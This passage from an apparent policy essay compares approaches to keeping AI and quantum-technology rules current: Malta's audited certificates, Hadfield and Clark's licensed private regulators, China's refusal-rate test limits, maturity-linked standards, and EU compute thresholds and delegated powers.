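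A developer that wants a certificate writes a "blueprint" that explains what its system does, how accurate it should be and how far it can prevent bias. An independent auditor approved by the authority checks the code and the developer's procedures against this document. The system normally needs a "harness", software that monitors inputs and outputs and reacts if they go beyond declared limits. It also needs a technical administrator, who can step in to limit harm, and a secure log for investigators. The developer must repeat the audit every two years and after any major change. If the system behaves differently from its plain-English description, the description prevails in law.

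Ellul and colleagues argue that regulation should target the activity rather than the technology, because a biased insurance decision is just as harmful when a person makes it. Sector regulators therefore choose where to require the audit. Malta's financial regulator required it for cryptocurrency businesses, and the country's health authority required it for the national COVID-19 tracing app.

These two cases show that a regulator can adopt an existing audit instead of designing its own. In both, an authority required the audit, so they are not evidence of voluntary demand, and neither was mainly about AI. Malta does not appear to have published how many AI systems it has certified. That figure would also help supporters of a voluntary certificate for quantum companies judge whether developers will pay for an audit that no law requires.

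### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a different way to keep rules up to date. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which could be regulated under the plan. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while standards bodies lack the democratic authority to settle questions of value. In their view, ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates both problems because it calls for objectives such as fairness but lets each company decide what they mean.

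They would divide the work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or as a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and must show that their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Each company that builds or uses the AI must hire one of the licensed regulators, and can switch to another.
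4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, monitors the company and can impose fines.
5. The government audits the regulators, which must keep achieving the outcome to keep their licences.

For instance, a private regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from every vehicle and use machine learning to spot risky behaviour before it causes a crash. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in better monitoring tools. The government could keep the same target while the methods improved.

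Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and many top-rated securities later failed. Hadfield and Clark propose that a regulator that misses the government's target should lose its licence. That could work for fraud or car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but it would work poorly for catastrophic risks from frontier models, because years without a disaster could reflect either good regulation or luck. For those risks, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods directly, which requires the technical skill that the plan assumes it lacks.

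China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a technical document published in 2024 added numerical limits that officials can revise without rewriting the rules. In tests, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. But Hadfield and Clark point out that the effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown, and a one-party state can move faster because it does not have to win public agreement on which questions a model should refuse.

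### Tying a standard's force to maturity

The October 2026 proposal *Governing the Rule Space* would make quantum standards stricter as the technology matures. It would also give each standard a review or expiry date, so that one meant to be temporary does not become permanent through neglect.

The article's approach to supply chains suggests how such a trigger could work. An authority would publish thresholds in advance, for example for dependence on a single supplier, and check them every year. If a threshold were crossed, the authority would have to compare the alternatives, explain its choice and let courts and excluded companies examine it, but the law would not change automatically. The authority could not trade away fundamental rights, non-discrimination or access to a remedy.

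This is more cautious than an automatic switch, and probably better for a technology as varied as quantum computing, where no single number measures maturity. But it also makes it easy for an authority that prefers to do nothing to justify that choice. The article gives maturity-linked standards only a paragraph and does not define the stages. It also describes its wider framework as a proposal that has not yet been shown to work, and suggests comparing real decisions made with and without it.

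### Predictability, parliaments and lobbying

Companies object that they cannot plan around rules that may change. A developer might budget for a training run below the threshold, then acquire new duties halfway through because the Commission lowered it. Member states complained that the Commission's proposal to start the high-risk duties once standards were ready lacked clear criteria and predictability (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*). Legislators can reduce the problem by setting notice periods and applying a new threshold only to training runs that start after it takes effect. Fixed rules are not always predictable either. The EU moved the fixed date for stand-alone high-risk systems less than a week before it arrived.

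Delegated powers also shift decisions away from elected legislators. Moving the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would sound technical but could release many developers from their duties. The Omnibus, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), goes further by requiring the Commission to specify by August 2027 which high-risk duties can be relaxed for products that other EU laws already cover, though the changes must not reduce the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act or take back the power, but they cannot amend the act, and Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those absent, to block one. Legislators would keep more control if they stated what a threshold is for, such as covering every model that can give expert help with a biological weapon, and delegated only the number.

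Scheduled reviews give lobbyists a date to prepare for, and the companies affected usually have more staff to lobby than consumer groups do. But abolishing reviews would not stop the lobbying. Businesses persuaded Colorado to replace its AI law before its main duties took effect. A scheduled review can be more open than the process in Colorado if the reviewer has to publish its evidence and recommendations before legislators act.

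Expiry dates are riskier, because opponents can end a law just by blocking the vote to renew it. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from certain lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks. Although few people had argued that this protection was no longer needed, the act lapsed on 30 September 2025, as a budget dispute was about to shut down the government, and Congress revived it only temporarily that November. Expiry dates therefore suit exemptions, such as a sandbox waiver, better than safety duties, because an accidental lapse then restores the ordinary rules instead of removing a protection for the public.

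### Who measures the trigger?

Adjustable rules depend on someone noticing when to adjust them. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Developers calculate their own training compute, so the EU also needs people who can check their figures.

Compute is easier to check than most alternatives. A large training run leaves records of chips, electricity and cloud bills, which an inspector can use to recalculate the total. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would follow the risk more closely, but it needs reliable tests, which experts have not yet agreed on. Maturity is even harder to check because it depends on technical performance, how widely people use a product and what they use it for.

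A regulator could therefore keep compute as a first filter and use tests of what models can do to correct misclassifications on either side of the threshold. EU rules already allow this, because the EU can designate models below the threshold and developers can contest their classification above it. Both mechanisms depend on the AI Office and its scientific panel having enough access and expertise to disagree with a developer about its own model.
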